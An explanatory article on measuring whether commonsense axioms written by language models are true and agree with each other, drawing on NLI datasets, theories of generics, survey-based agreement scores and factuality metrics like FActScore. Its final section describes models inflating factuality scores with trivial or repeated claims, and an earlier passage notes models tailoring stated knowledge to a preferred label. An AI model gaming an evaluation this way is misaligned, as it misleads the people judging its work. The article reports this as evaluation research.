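# Measuring whether commonsense statements written by language models are true and agree with each other

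## Commonsense axioms and why they are hard to check

In research on language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, a commonsense axiom is a self-contained sentence of everyday background knowledge that supports an inference, such as "A person standing outside a building is not inside it." It is an ordinary claim about the world and can be false, unlike the axioms of logic or geometry, which mathematicians take as given. Models write commonsense axioms on request, and researchers have tried to measure how many of them are true and whether they agree with each other. Some of that work draws its problems from natural language inference, a task that tests whether a system can work out what a text implies.

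### Natural language inference

In natural language inference (NLI), a system is given two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and has to decide what the premise implies about the hypothesis. The label is entailment if the premise supports the hypothesis, contradiction if the premise rules it out, and neutral if it does neither. In *Filling the Gap*, a study of axioms written by a language model, Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025) start from the usual definition, under which a premise entails a hypothesis if a typical reader with ordinary background knowledge would infer from the premise that the hypothesis is likely true. This standard is looser than logical proof. It makes background knowledge part of the task, but nobody has fixed how much of it a system may use.

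The best-known dataset is the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues built from photo captions (*A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, 2015). They showed paid online workers a caption without its photo and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, they gave the examples "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". They told workers to rely on the caption and "what you know about the world". The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs, in which the original captions (premises) are about 14 words long and the new ones (hypotheses) about eight.

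For a tenth of the pairs, four more people each chose a label. The gold label, which the dataset records as the right answer, is the one that at least three of the five people chose. All five agreed on 58% of these pairs, and on 2% no label got three votes. Agreement was weakest on neutral pairs. In one pair, the premise describes a smiling woman in costume with an umbrella, and the hypothesis is that a happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella. Three people labeled this pair neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

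Bowman and colleagues also had to decide what counts as a contradiction. "A boat sank in the Pacific" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic" contradict each other only if both are about the same boat. Using captions mostly removed this doubt, because the workers could assume that the premise and hypothesis described the same scene.

Adversarial NLI (ANLI) was designed to be harder. Nie, Williams and colleagues (*Adversarial NLI*, 2019) gave workers a passage of several sentences and a target label, and asked them to write a hypothesis that fit the label but that a strong model would label wrongly. Workers saw the model's answer immediately and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in later rounds. Other people then checked that the worker's label was right and the model's wrong. After each of the three rounds, the team trained a stronger model on the new problems.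 The passages came from Wikipedia in the first two rounds, and the third round added news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, and how-to articles.

One news passage describes a goose that ran onto a rugby field while the crowd chanted its name. The passage entails the hypothesis that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name, but the model answered neutral. The missing step is something like "people who chant a name at someone believe it is that person's name", which people would not normally write down. When the team sorted 500 problems from each round by hand, an average of 58% required outside knowledge or additional facts.

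Models have improved on ANLI but still make many errors. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) measured accuracies of 77.9% for Grok 4.7 (on a sample of the problems) and 75.2% for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B. The RoBERTa model released by Nie's team scored 56.1%, and guessing would give 33%.

But a correct label is weak evidence that a model used the right knowledge. Nie and colleagues trained a RoBERTa model on hypotheses alone, without their premises, and it still labelled 71% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. It could do this because the workers' habits affected the wording. For example, a hypothesis containing "not" is more likely to be a contradiction. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis found the same weakness by deleting all the nouns from MNLI, a dataset similar to SNLI but with more varied texts. Systems that answer without first reasoning kept between 36% and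 72% of their margin over chance. On ANLI, the same systems kept 14% to 29%. To find out what background knowledge a model can supply, researchers have to get it to write that knowledge out.

### From a grin to an axiom

One caption in SNLI's test set, which *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (2022) reprints, describes a woman with a green headscarf, a blue shirt and "a very big grin". Take as the hypothesis "The woman has been shot." The caption contains nothing about guns or injuries, or about how she is feeling beyond the grin. Most readers will still answer contradiction, and they get there with an unstated premise of their own:

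- Premise: the woman has a very big grin.
- Axiom: a person who has just been shot does not grin broadly.
- Conclusion: the woman has not just been shot.

Without the word "just", the axiom is false as a strict rule, because a woman who was shot two years ago may grin broadly. With it, the argument also depends on the assumption that the hypothesis is about the moment of the photograph. Most people make both adjustments without noticing, but a model that writes the axiom may not.

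The same caption is also paired with the hypothesis that the woman is young. Everyday knowledge doesn't settle whether she is, so the sensible answer is neutral. A model that has to produce an axiom anyway might write that women in green headscarves are young. This statement is false, even though it has the right form and would lead a reader to answer entailment.

Jayaweera and colleagues define an axiom as "a basic, self-evident principle or rule", in natural language, that reflects a widely held understanding and needs neither expertise nor formal proof. This definition describes what they want from the model, but a particular output may not meet it, and the headscarf sentence would not.

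### Two ways to elicit an axiom

The direct way to get commonsense knowledge from a model is to ask for it before asking for the answer. Jayaweera and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-70B a premise and a hypothesis and asked it to "provide the commonsense knowledge that is necessary" to understand how the two are related. The prompt asked for concrete, widely accepted facts and included three worked examples. The model named a type of knowledge, then wrote one sentence. A second prompt gave the model the premise, the hypothesis and that sentence, and asked for the label.

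The alternative is to ask for the label straight away, with a one-sentence explanation, and treat the explanation as the axiom. The team also did this, on the same 2,000 SNLI pairs and 2,000 ANLI pairs, and ran each prompt five times.

Asking a model for knowledge first produces a different kind of sentence from asking it for a label and an explanation. One SNLI premise describes people standing outside, talking in front of a building with a sign, and the hypothesis is that they aren't inside the building. When asked for knowledge first, the model wrote, "When people are standing outside a building, they are not inside the building." This statement is general, and someone who has never seen the pair can judge it. When asked for a label and an explanation, the model replied that the premise gave no information about where the group was relative to the building. That reply is wrong about the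 pair, and it makes no claim about how the world works, so checking it means rereading the premise. Jayaweera and colleagues noticed that explanations tended to restate the premise and hypothesis in this way, which makes a high score for an explanation hard to compare with a high score for an axiom.

Human explanations are just as mixed. In e-SNLI, which adds human-written explanations to SNLI, one annotator wrote that nobody can stand on a pier and be in a boat at the same time, which would pass as an axiom. Another explanation is only that one phrase about a red shirt rephrases the other.

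Independent evidence gives some support for asking for the knowledge first. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reports tests of 12 models on everyday physical tasks that an unstated condition makes impossible, with a lot of distracting arithmetic added. All the models tended to miss the condition, especially as the distractions increased. Light prompting largely fixed this, which suggests that the models had the knowledge but failed to use it. However, those tasks are not NLI problems, and adding axioms did not consistently improve overall accuracy in Jayaweera and colleagues' experiments. Asking first also has a drawback, because the model can see the hypothesis while it writes and can tailor the "knowledge" to a label it was already likely to choose.

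### Who uses them

Earlier NLI systems drew background knowledge from collections such as ConceptNet, a public network of everyday facts. Jayaweera and colleagues object that these collections have too many gaps and that a fact retrieved for a sentence pair may be irrelevant to it. A language model can instead write a statement specifically for each pair. Researchers have also used generated knowledge for question answering and dialogue systems.

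Logic solvers, programs that draw conclusions mechanically from formal statements, need written commonsense rules even more, since they can use only what someone has entered. *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026) describes ARGOS, a system in which a language model supplies the missing rules. For example, to reject the claim that an arctic fox turns white because white absorbs the sun, the solver needs the rule that a white coat reflects sunlight. The same model also decides whether a rule counts as common sense. In a human review of 50 proposed rules, that decision was right 76% of the time.

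### Why there is often nothing to check against

A reader can check in an atlas whether Rwanda has a coast, but no reference work has an entry on whether people grin just after being shot. Jayaweera and colleagues draw a related distinction between common knowledge, the widely known facts that people often state explicitly, and commonsense knowledge, which stays implicit. Methods that check a model's claims one by one against a document are much better suited to facts found in reference works.

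The written record has this gap because people leave out what they expect others to know already. Researchers call the resulting distortion reporting bias. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, repeat the standard example that "people murder" is a more likely phrase in text than "people breathe". They trace the habit to the philosopher Paul Grice's conversational maxims, one of which is to give no more information than the occasion requires. For example, someone captioning a picture of a boy throwing a ball will not add that the ball will later fall.

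More text does not solve this problem. In LAION-2B, a huge collection of image captions from the web, Kamath and colleagues estimated that only 0.1% of captions describe a real spatial relation, such as one thing being under another. By comparison, the word "black" appears in 3.2%. Their counts cover only captions and four kinds of content (space, time, number and negation), so they don't measure how rare common sense is in text generally. But SNLI's premises are also captions, and the knowledge an SNLI problem needs is often what a caption writer would leave out.

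People tend to leave obvious truths unstated, so a search may find no passage that states an axiom, and its absence isn't evidence against the axiom. Counting how often people write about something doesn't help much either, because they write about murder more often than breathing, even though breathing is far more common.

The datasets give a gold label for each pair of texts, but no correct axiom to go with it. More than one axiom could also be correct for the same pair. For the grinning woman, "a person who has just been shot is in pain" would work about as well as the sentence about grinning, if we also assume that people in pain rarely grin. Because they had no reference axioms to compare against, Jayaweera and colleagues had a second language model rate each axiom and used the ratings to calculate a score called the net correct rate.

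### Truth, stability and logical consistency

Three questions about a model's axioms are easy to confuse: whether each statement is true, whether the model writes an equivalent statement when given the same prompt again, and whether all the statements can be true together.

Many papers, including one by Jayaweera and colleagues, use "consistency" to mean giving the same answer across runs. "Stability" is a safer word for this, because logicians already use "consistency" to mean that a set of statements can all be true at once.

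Truth and stability are separate properties, and a model's output can easily have one without the other. Given the prompt about the grinning woman twice, a model might write first that people who have just been shot do not grin, and then that a broad grin is usually a sign of happiness. Both statements are reasonable, but the model has not repeated itself. Another model might write on every run that women in green headscarves are young, which is stable but false.

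Checking statements one at a time, or even in pairs, can miss a conflict, because logical consistency is a property of the whole set. For example, "everyone who grins is happy", "nobody who has been shot is happy" and "some people who have been shot grin" cannot all be true, although any two of them can be true together.

Statements that are all true cannot contradict each other. A contradiction therefore proves that at least one statement is false, even without a document to check against, but it doesn't show which one. The absence of contradictions doesn't prove that the statements are true, since false statements can also be consistent with each other, as in a carefully plotted novel.

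Cotnareanu and colleagues assume that a problem's premises and all the commonsense rules can be true together, and they prove that the answer then does not depend on which of those rules the system adds. Without that assumption, a logic solver could prove a claim about the arctic fox using some of the rules and refute it using others.

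## What it means for a commonsense statement to be true

Anyone who scores axioms for truth first has to decide what would make one true, and researchers have decided this in different ways. Some treat a statement as simply correct or incorrect. Others allow it exceptions, place it on a scale of plausibility, or count how many people accept it. The choice makes little difference for the first statement below and a lot for the other three:

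- A person standing outside a building is not inside it.
- Birds fly.
- Lightning never strikes the same place twice.
- Eighty percent of success is showing up.

### Correct or incorrect

The simplest assumption is that every statement has one right label and the metric only has to find it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *VERA*, spelled out what a statement must be like for this to work. They trained a language model, Vera, to rate commonsense statements, and they limited it to statements that meet five conditions:

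1. The statement is in natural language.
2. It is declarative, which rules out questions.
3. It is self-contained, so a reader needs no further context to understand it.
4. It has an objective label, correct or incorrect.
5. People could in principle choose that label using widely held commonsense knowledge.

The third condition excludes explanations that only make sense alongside the premise. The fifth excludes encyclopedic facts, such as Ljubljana being the capital of Slovenia.

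The statement about the building meets all five conditions, unless someone raises the case of a person standing in a doorway. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" fails the fourth condition. Success has no unit of measurement, so 80% of it has no clear meaning, and a person who rejects the saying may only mean that talent matters more.

The saying about lightning can be objectively labeled "incorrect", because lightning hits the Empire State Building about 20 times a year. It is less clear whether the saying meets the fifth condition, because many people have only ever heard the saying. A false belief isn't knowledge, however many people hold it. But a labeler can't easily tell which of their own widely shared beliefs are false, so in practice the fifth condition partly depends on what most people think.

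"Birds fly" causes a different problem. A labeler who takes it to mean that all birds fly will think of penguins and mark it incorrect. Another who reads it as ordinary English will mark it correct, though both may know the same facts about birds. Liu and colleagues admit that their conditions are "somewhat strict". This matters a good deal for axioms, since people express much of their everyday knowledge in sentences like "birds fly".

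### Statements that tolerate exceptions

Linguists and philosophers call such sentences generics. A generic expresses a generalization without indicating how many members of the group it covers. *Generic Generalizations*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, notes that "all ravens" or "most ravens" answers the question of how many ravens are black, but "ravens are black" does not.

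Whether a generic is true depends little on how many members of the group fit it. People accept "ducks lay eggs", although only mature females do, and reject "ducks are female", although every duck that lays eggs is female. They accept "ticks carry Lyme disease", although only about 1% of ticks carry it, and reject "humans are right-handed", although more than 90% of humans are. Adding "usually" can also make a false statement true, since "books are paperbacks" is false but "books are usually paperbacks" is true.

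Many theorists write the structure of "birds fly" like this:

Gen *x* [Bird(*x*)] [Flies(*x*)]

The first bracket gives what the sentence is about, and the second gives the property. Gen connects them, as "all" or "most" could. The notation does not define Gen, and the theories differ on what it means.

Cohen (2022), in *Genericity*, follows the linguist Greg Carlson in dividing accounts of generics into two families. On inductivist theories, a generic is true if enough of the relevant individuals have the property. On "rules and regulations" theories, it is true if a certain physical, biological, social or moral rule is in force. In the table, which takes its problem cases from Cohen, the first four accounts are inductivist and the last three are "rules and regulations" theories.

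| Account | Why "ravens are black" is true | Problem case |
|---|---|---|
| Majority | Most ravens are black. | "Mammals bear live young" is true, though probably fewer than half of mammals do. |
| Majority of possible cases | Most possible ravens are black, giving more weight to worlds that work like ours. | Cheetahs run faster than any other animal, but another animal could easily have been faster. |
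| All relevant cases | Every relevant raven is black. | "Frenchmen eat horsemeat" passes as true, but it is hard to say which Frenchmen are the relevant ones. |
| All normal cases | Every normal raven is black. | "Bulgarians are good weightlifters" passes as true, but plenty of normal Bulgarians are not. |
| Property of the kind | Being black is a property of ravens as a kind. | The theory doesn't explain why being female is not a property of primary school teachers as a kind. |
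| Default rule | One may assume that a raven is black until something suggests otherwise. | Assuming that a primary school teacher is female is usually safe, but people reject the generic. |
| Stereotype | The raven of the cultural stereotype is black. | The stereotypical primary school teacher may be female too, and people still reject the generic. |

An advantage of inductivist theories is that the truth of a generic depends on things someone could observe, but no single way of counting fits all the examples. Theories based on rules can fit any example, because a rule can hold whatever individual ravens look like, but this also makes it unclear what evidence would show that a rule is in force. That is a serious drawback for scoring axioms, because a judge needs something to check.

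The account based on normal cases is probably the most usable for that purpose. Most people asked whether a normal bird flies will quickly give the same answer. The account also explains why "people are over three years old" is not true even though most people are, because babies are normal people too. But nobody has given an independent definition of "normal", so judges would have to rely on their own sense of it.

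People tend to forget exceptions even when they accept them in principle. Psychologists have found that adults and children who accept a generic, such as "ducks lay eggs", often also accept the false universal statement "all ducks lay eggs". People also accept a generic on weaker evidence if the property is striking or dangerous, as in "ticks carry disease". A reader may therefore accept a generic because of a few alarming cases, then treat it as true of nearly every case.

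A true generic may be little help with an inference problem. "Ticks carry Lyme disease" is true, but it doesn't make it likely that the tick that bit a particular hiker carried the disease. "Birds fly" can also mislead if the bird in the premise is a penguin. Conversely, people reject "humans are right-handed", but so many humans are right-handed that a woman signing a letter is more than 90% likely to be using her right hand. A metric that rewards true generics could therefore score the statement about ticks above the one about handedness, even though the one about handedness is a better guide to inference.

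This tolerance for exceptions makes no difference to the other three statements on the list. The one about the building has no notable exceptions. The saying about lightning contains "never", so a single repeated strike in the same place refutes it. The saying about success gives a percentage, so by definition it is not a generic.

One remedy is to have the model include a quantifier, such as "most", in the axiom. "Most birds can fly" is easier to judge than "birds fly", and it makes clear that there are exceptions, such as penguins. But the model may hedge too much. "Birds may fly" would be true in almost any world with birds, and it supports almost no conclusions.

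### Degrees of plausibility

A plausibility scale allows scores between "correct" and "incorrect". For example, "A person who has just been shot does not grin broadly" is very plausible but not certain, because people in shock do strange things. A high score below the maximum describes it better than either label.

Vera gives each statement a score between 0 and 1, which Liu and colleagues call its plausibility. They assume that the true label is either "correct" or "incorrect", and the score expresses Vera's confidence that it is "correct", with 0.5 as the dividing line. A score of 0.7 for "birds fly" therefore means that Vera's confidence in the label "correct" is 70%. It doesn't measure the share of birds that fly, the share of people who would accept the sentence, or how well the sentence fits what people know about birds. A researcher would need different evidence to check each of these.

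Plausibility in the last sense is a matter of degree even for someone who is sure of all the facts. Some evidence suggests that a single right answer hides these degrees. In *Plausibly Problematic Questions in Multiple-Choice Benchmarks for Commonsense Reasoning*, Palta, Balepur and colleagues collected 5,000 plausibility ratings for the answers to 250 questions from two benchmarks (standard tests for models). For more than 20% of the questions, the answer rated most plausible was not the one the benchmark marked correct. Junias and Pacheco (2026) similarly argue in *LOGICAL-COMMONSENSEQA* that commonsense reasoning often involves weighing several plausible interpretations instead of picking one answer.

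The mismatch doesn't prove that the gold answers are wrong, since the raters could be mistaken too. But it affects Vera, because Liu and colleagues made many of its training statements from multiple-choice questions and labeled only one answer to each question as correct. They labeled the other answers incorrect, whether they were nearly as good or absurd.

On a plausibility scale, the statement about the building would score near the top, and "birds fly" not far below. The saying about lightning might also score well with people who have heard it all their lives, because plausibility measures fit with ordinary knowledge, and people can mistake a popular error for ordinary knowledge. "Eighty percent of success is showing up" would probably score somewhere in the middle. A middling average is hard to interpret because every rater may find the saying half convincing, or half may love it while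 the rest think it is nonsense. Distinguishing these cases requires looking at the individual ratings.

### Agreement in a population

Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, follow a view from the social sciences that common sense is a system of beliefs that members of a community uphold together. On this view, a person has common sense if their beliefs match the community's. They give up the idea of a correct label, partly in response to audits of commonsense benchmarks in which relabeling contradicted up to a quarter of the recorded answers.

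The ratings came from an earlier study by Whiting and Watts, who collected them in September 2022. The 4,407 statements came from news stories, political campaign emails, aphorisms, two collections of everyday knowledge built for AI, and sentences that online participants had written. The raters were 2,046 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and nearly all of them lived in the United States. Each person rated 50 random statements, saying whether they agreed with each one and whether they thought most other people would. This gave about 23 ratings per statement.

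Nguyen and colleagues turn the answers into two scores for each person. Consensus is the share of statements on which the person's own opinion matches the majority's. Awareness is the share on which the person correctly predicts the majority's opinion. The overall score, which they call commonsensicality, is the geometric mean of the two:

commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

A geometric mean penalizes imbalance. Someone with 90% consensus and 40% awareness scores 60%, where an ordinary average would give 65%.

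Of the 21 people who rated the statement "Eighty percent of success is showing up," 12 agreed, so "agree" became the majority opinion. To get full credit, a person or model had to agree with the statement and predict that most others would too. Claude 3 Opus disagreed but correctly predicted that most people would agree, so it lost credit for consensus and earned credit for awareness. This method treats a majority of 12 to 9 the same as a unanimous one. If two of the 12 had changed their minds, the majority opinion would have been "disagree."

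The team put the same two questions to 35 language models. Mixtral-8x22B scored highest, at 82.3%, and outscored 64.5% of the human participants. The median person scored 79.4%, and 25 of the 35 models scored below that. Within model families, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 8.6 points. However, scores did not correlate significantly with the models' ratings on LMArena, a site where users compare two chatbots' answers and choose the better one. Flan-T5-XXL, a fairly small model from 2022, scored about the same as a version of GPT-4 from April 2024.

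These rankings are out of date. All but one of the 35 models came out before 2025, most of them in 2023 and 2024. The exception, GPT-5, scored 75.7% after the team told it to answer without explanation or reasoning. In the two components of that score, it predicted the majority's opinion 79.6% of the time, but its own answer matched that opinion only 71.9% of the time. A model that recognized popular sayings but answered that it disagreed with them would produce a gap like this, so a lower score isn't necessarily a sign of less knowledge.

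A second set of scores describes statements instead of people. If *p* is the share of raters who agree with a statement, then:

- consensus = 2 × |*p* − 0.5|
- awareness = the share of raters who correctly predict the majority's opinion
- commonsensicality = √(consensus × awareness)

For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 raters agreed and 21 thought that most others would. This gives a consensus of 0.73, an awareness of 0.95 and a commonsensicality of 0.83. For the saying about success, consensus is only 0.14, so its commonsensicality could not have exceeded 0.38 even if every rater had predicted the majority correctly. This version of the score therefore does reflect how narrow the majority was.

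A statement that everyone rejects gets a consensus of 1, just like one that everyone accepts. A high score shows that people agree about a statement, but not whether they accept or reject it. Anyone using these scores for axioms would also have to look at *p*.

Nguyen and colleagues then tested whether a model could stand in for a population. If a model answered "yes" with a probability of 70%, they treated this as 70% of an imaginary group saying yes, and scored each statement the same way they had for humans. They then correlated the model and human scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The correlation was .43 for the best models and .13 for GPT-4o. When the team split the human raters into two random halves, the two halves' scores correlated at .60.

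The gap is probably wider than those two figures suggest. Each half had only about a dozen raters per statement, so chance affected both halves' scores, while the team compared the models with the steadier scores from all the raters. The match was poor partly because many models put nearly all their probability on either yes or no, while people were often divided. At least for models of this generation, a model's probability of agreeing was a poor substitute for a survey of people.

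People agreed more about statements of fact than about opinions, which scored 9.4 points lower on average. They also agreed more about the physical world than about social life, and more about literal statements than about figures of speech. Axioms for inference problems are mostly literal statements about ordinary things, so they should get more agreement than this collection, which included 709 aphorisms and hundreds of claims from campaign emails.

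### When the majority is wrong

An obvious objection is that most people can be mistaken. If 15 of 23 raters agree that lightning never strikes the same place twice, then "agree" is scored as the right answer, and a model that correctly disagrees loses points. Asking the raters how sure they are may not reveal the problem. As *Inter-Item Differences in Metacognitive Judgments* discusses, psychologists have observed in several domains that when people choose between two answers, their confidence reflects how widely others share their choice more than whether it is accurate.

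Defenders of the agreement view can reply that common sense is a social fact. People need shared beliefs to deal with each other, and they need to know that others share them. This is why Nguyen and colleagues measure awareness as well as consensus. They say explicitly that their score requires no truth beyond "what people articulate as true". On this view, the saying about lightning is part of a community's common sense if most members accept it and expect others to, just as a word means what its speakers use it to mean.

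The reply holds when the goal is to predict how people will understand a text. The usual definition of entailment refers to what a typical reader would infer. If a story mentions that lightning hit an oak last summer and a character shelters under it in a storm, some readers will conclude that the character is safe. A system meant to follow their reasoning needs to know the popular belief that lightning never strikes the same place twice, whether or not it is true.

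The case for judging truth by survey is much weaker when the goal is to find out whether a model's axioms are true. Someone sheltering under an oak needs to know what lightning does, and the tree is no safer if most people believe it is safe. Cohen raises a similar objection to the stereotype theory of generics. People who say that ravens are black are talking about ravens, but the theory treats this as a claim about their culture's beliefs. Survey results are still useful if they are reported as the share of a particular group who accept a statement.

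### Whose experience counts

A score based on agreement also depends on whom the researchers ask. Nguyen and colleagues say that their "humans" are English-speaking workers on one website, and that they don't know how the models would compare with a different group, such as American college students. The second survey question asked what "most people" would think, and left each rater to decide which people that meant. People can also misjudge what others believe. In the same research project, they overestimated how many others would agree with statements about religion, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *How “Common” is Common Sense?*

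The earlier study by Whiting and Watts found few beliefs that a whole group shared, and agreement fell sharply as groups got larger. The University of Pennsylvania's *Researchers examine the self-serving fiction of ‘objective’ political news* reports that age, education and political leaning had no significant influence on how commonsensical a person was. Communities could still differ in what they believe, because a person's score depends only on how often they match the majority. Two groups could get the same average score while rejecting completely different statements.

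Disability shows more clearly how majority and minority experiences can differ. One question in CommonsenseQA, a widely used benchmark, asks what a light breakfast before work would help someone avoid, and the recorded answer is a full stomach. Halevy, Wenzel and colleagues (2026), in *Common Sense or Ableism?*, point out that many people with long COVID have digestive problems, so indigestion or a stomachache is a more likely answer for them.

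Five members of the team checked 900 questions, 300 from each of three commonsense benchmarks. They flagged a question if its recorded answer would be impossible or extremely unlikely for someone who is autistic, has long COVID or has a vision impairment. They chose these conditions because members of the team had them. About 15% of the questions were flagged by at least one annotator with the relevant disability. One annotator flagged a question about whether a smile or a frown shows sadness, because it relies on the assumption that people communicate emotions through their faces. The axiom that a broad grin is a sign of happiness relies on a similar one.

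The 15% is an uncertain estimate because the study had two annotators with each disability, and they seldom flagged the same questions. For any one disability and benchmark, at most 2% of the questions were flagged by both. The study is therefore better evidence that such questions exist than of how common they are. Halevy and colleagues also warn that disabled people are not a uniform group and that their labels shouldn't serve as universal answers.

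Still, it shows what a majority vote can miss. Halevy and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 400 million people have long COVID, or about one person in 20 worldwide. A panel of 23 raters that matched the world's population would include about one of them. If only that person rejected the statement about breakfast, its consensus score would still be 0.91. The score would accurately summarize the panel's opinion, but the statement would be a bad axiom for a story about someone with long COVID.

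An axiom writer could deal with this by adjusting the statement to the person in the premise, but the models in the study were not good at this. The team told GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Llama-3.3-70B that the person in a question had one of the three disabilities. The models should then have changed their answers to the questions that the disabled annotators had flagged and kept their answers to the rest. With flagged and unflagged questions weighted equally, the models were right between 34% and 70% of the time, depending on the model, benchmark and disability, where guessing would give 50%. Their most common mistake was keeping the recorded answer to a flagged question.

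## Checking statements against documents and with trained plausibility models

Before researchers began asking general-purpose chatbots to rate statements, they had two main ways to score truth automatically. They could look for a document that supports the statement, or train a model on statements labeled correct or incorrect and have it score new ones. Document checks work well for facts about people, places and events, but they fail on most commonsense axioms. A trained model can score an axiom that no document states, but the quality of its training labels limits the accuracy of its scores.

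### Splitting a text and looking up the pieces

Most document-based metrics follow a procedure called decompose-then-verify, which means splitting a text into small claims and checking each one. The best-known version comes from Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*. They wanted a score for long answers, where a single sentence often contains both true and false claims. FActScore works in five steps:

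1. Ask a model for a biography of a named person.
2. Split the answer into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information.
3. Retrieve relevant passages from a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia.
4. Label each atomic fact as supported or not supported by the source.
5. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

If a biography splits into 30 atomic facts and Wikipedia supports 18 of them, the biography scores 60%. A model's FActScore is the average score of the biographies it writes, excluding requests it declines.

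Min and colleagues first had people label the facts in biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which searches the web, 71.5%. The labeling cost about $4 per biography, so the team also automated it by having a language model read the retrieved passages and answer "True or False?" for each fact. For each of the three systems, some version of this checker came within two points of the human score, but no single version did so for all three.

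An overall score can be nearly right even when many individual labels are wrong, because errors in both directions cancel out over thousands of facts. Labeling InstructGPT's facts at random, for example, would have given a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the human score. A small error in the overall score therefore doesn't show that the label on any particular axiom is reliable.

### An axiom in the pipeline

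Suppose someone uses FActScore to check an axiom written by a model, "A person standing outside a building is not inside it." Splitting the axiom in two could produce "a person is standing outside a building" and "a person is not inside a building", but the axiom implies neither of these. It means only that the second holds whenever the first does. The axiom therefore has to stay whole, so its score can only be 0% or 100%.

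Choosing a document to check against is also harder for commonsense statements than for biographies, which have an obvious Wikipedia article. An article about buildings probably covers materials and history, but its writers had no reason to mention that people outside a building are not inside it. If the search finds no supporting passage, the metric labels the axiom "not supported" and scores it 0%. "Lightning never strikes the same place twice" also scores 0%, although a reference article may well contradict it, so the score does not distinguish obvious truths from popular errors.

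A lack of any mention in the documents can count against a claim in a biography, but not against an axiom. For example, PerplexityAI wrote that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film "Cleopatra", but her Wikipedia page doesn't mention the film and the film's page doesn't mention her. An encyclopedia would normally list a notable role, so the omission is some evidence that the claim is false.

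Min and colleagues acknowledged that FActScore relies on three assumptions: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source doesn't conflict with itself. "Birds fly" fits the first and third assumptions poorly, because an encyclopedia will describe flying birds in one article and flightless penguins in another. The researchers chose biographies because these consist of specific, objective facts, and advised against using FActScore for nuanced or debatable facts.

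A language model checking a statement could ignore the passages and answer "True" from what it learned in training. That would give the building axiom the right label, but the score would reflect the model's training instead of the documents. Scores produced this way can be far too high. When ChatGPT checked InstructGPT's biographies without any passages, it gave them a score of 82.1%, nearly double the score from human checkers.

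### What later metrics do with general statements

Later metrics have several ways of handling statements that are hard to verify, and none of them suits axioms. *VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only "verifiable claims", each describing a single event or state with the details needed to identify who or what it is about. It leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. This restriction was partly a response to SAFE, an earlier metric that checks claims with web searches and had extracted trivia such as "3.2 is a number". Human raters preferred VeriScore's list of claims to SAFE's in 334 of 360 comparisons.

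VeriScore then enters each claim into Google and has a language model compare it with up to ten results. When people did this comparison for 320 claims, they found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. Because contradictions were rare, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups into one label, "unsupported". About 94% of the "unsupported" claims in this sample were inconclusive.

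One of the inconclusive claims, "As a battery discharges, the chemical reactions inside the battery slow down," reads much like an axiom. The team searched further and found only a popular science article that weakly contradicted it, depending on how one reads "discharges". They followed up 15 inconclusive claims in this way, and reading the full web pages instead of the search snippets confirmed only one.

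More recent evidence also suggests that "unsupported" does not reliably mean false. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026), two people independently labeled 300 claims that VeriScore had already checked. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Its verdicts also depended on the source. Checking the same biographies against the person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results lowered the share of supported claims by about 20 percentage points. These claims came from biographies and answers to factual questions. Wrong rejections would probably be more common for axioms, which are harder to find in print.

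Other metrics from 2026 filter claims by how specific they are. *NewsBench* (2026) keeps only claims specific enough to verify independently. *Nomad* (2026) looks for a specific fact such as a quantity, date, named entity or event. The building axiom has none of these, so it would probably be filtered out before checking, and a model could write hundreds of false axioms without affecting its score.

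*DeepFact* (2026) keeps "inconclusive" as a label separate from "supported" and "contradictory". This is more accurate than calling an unsettled claim unsupported, but a researcher whose axioms all come back "inconclusive" has learned very little. *Nomad* gives a claim a quarter of full credit if its cited source cannot be retrieved, on the grounds that a missing source is not a contradiction. That rule was designed for reports with citations, which axioms don't have.

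An axiom's wording can also affect whether it counts as verifiable. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a prompt from an earlier benchmark, FactBench, that counts "if X, then Y" claims as verifiable because a reader can judge whether Y plausibly follows from X. "If a person is standing outside a building, they are not inside it" would probably pass. But passing only makes the axiom eligible for checking, and a metric that checks claims against documents would still have to find a document that supports it.

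### Raising the score with trivial claims

A model can also raise its score on metrics of this kind by stating the obvious. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report that a normal biography of the French footballer Adil Rami scored 81.5%. They then prompted for something obviously true about him, repeated in different words. The answer, that he was a professional football player, part of a football squad and a player in a football league, scored 100%.

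That is a single example, but the team's larger experiment supports the same conclusion. They trained two models to write uninformative or repetitive biographies, then scored the biographies with and without Core, their remedy.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral-7B, uninformative | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral-7B, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
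| GPT-2, uninformative | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

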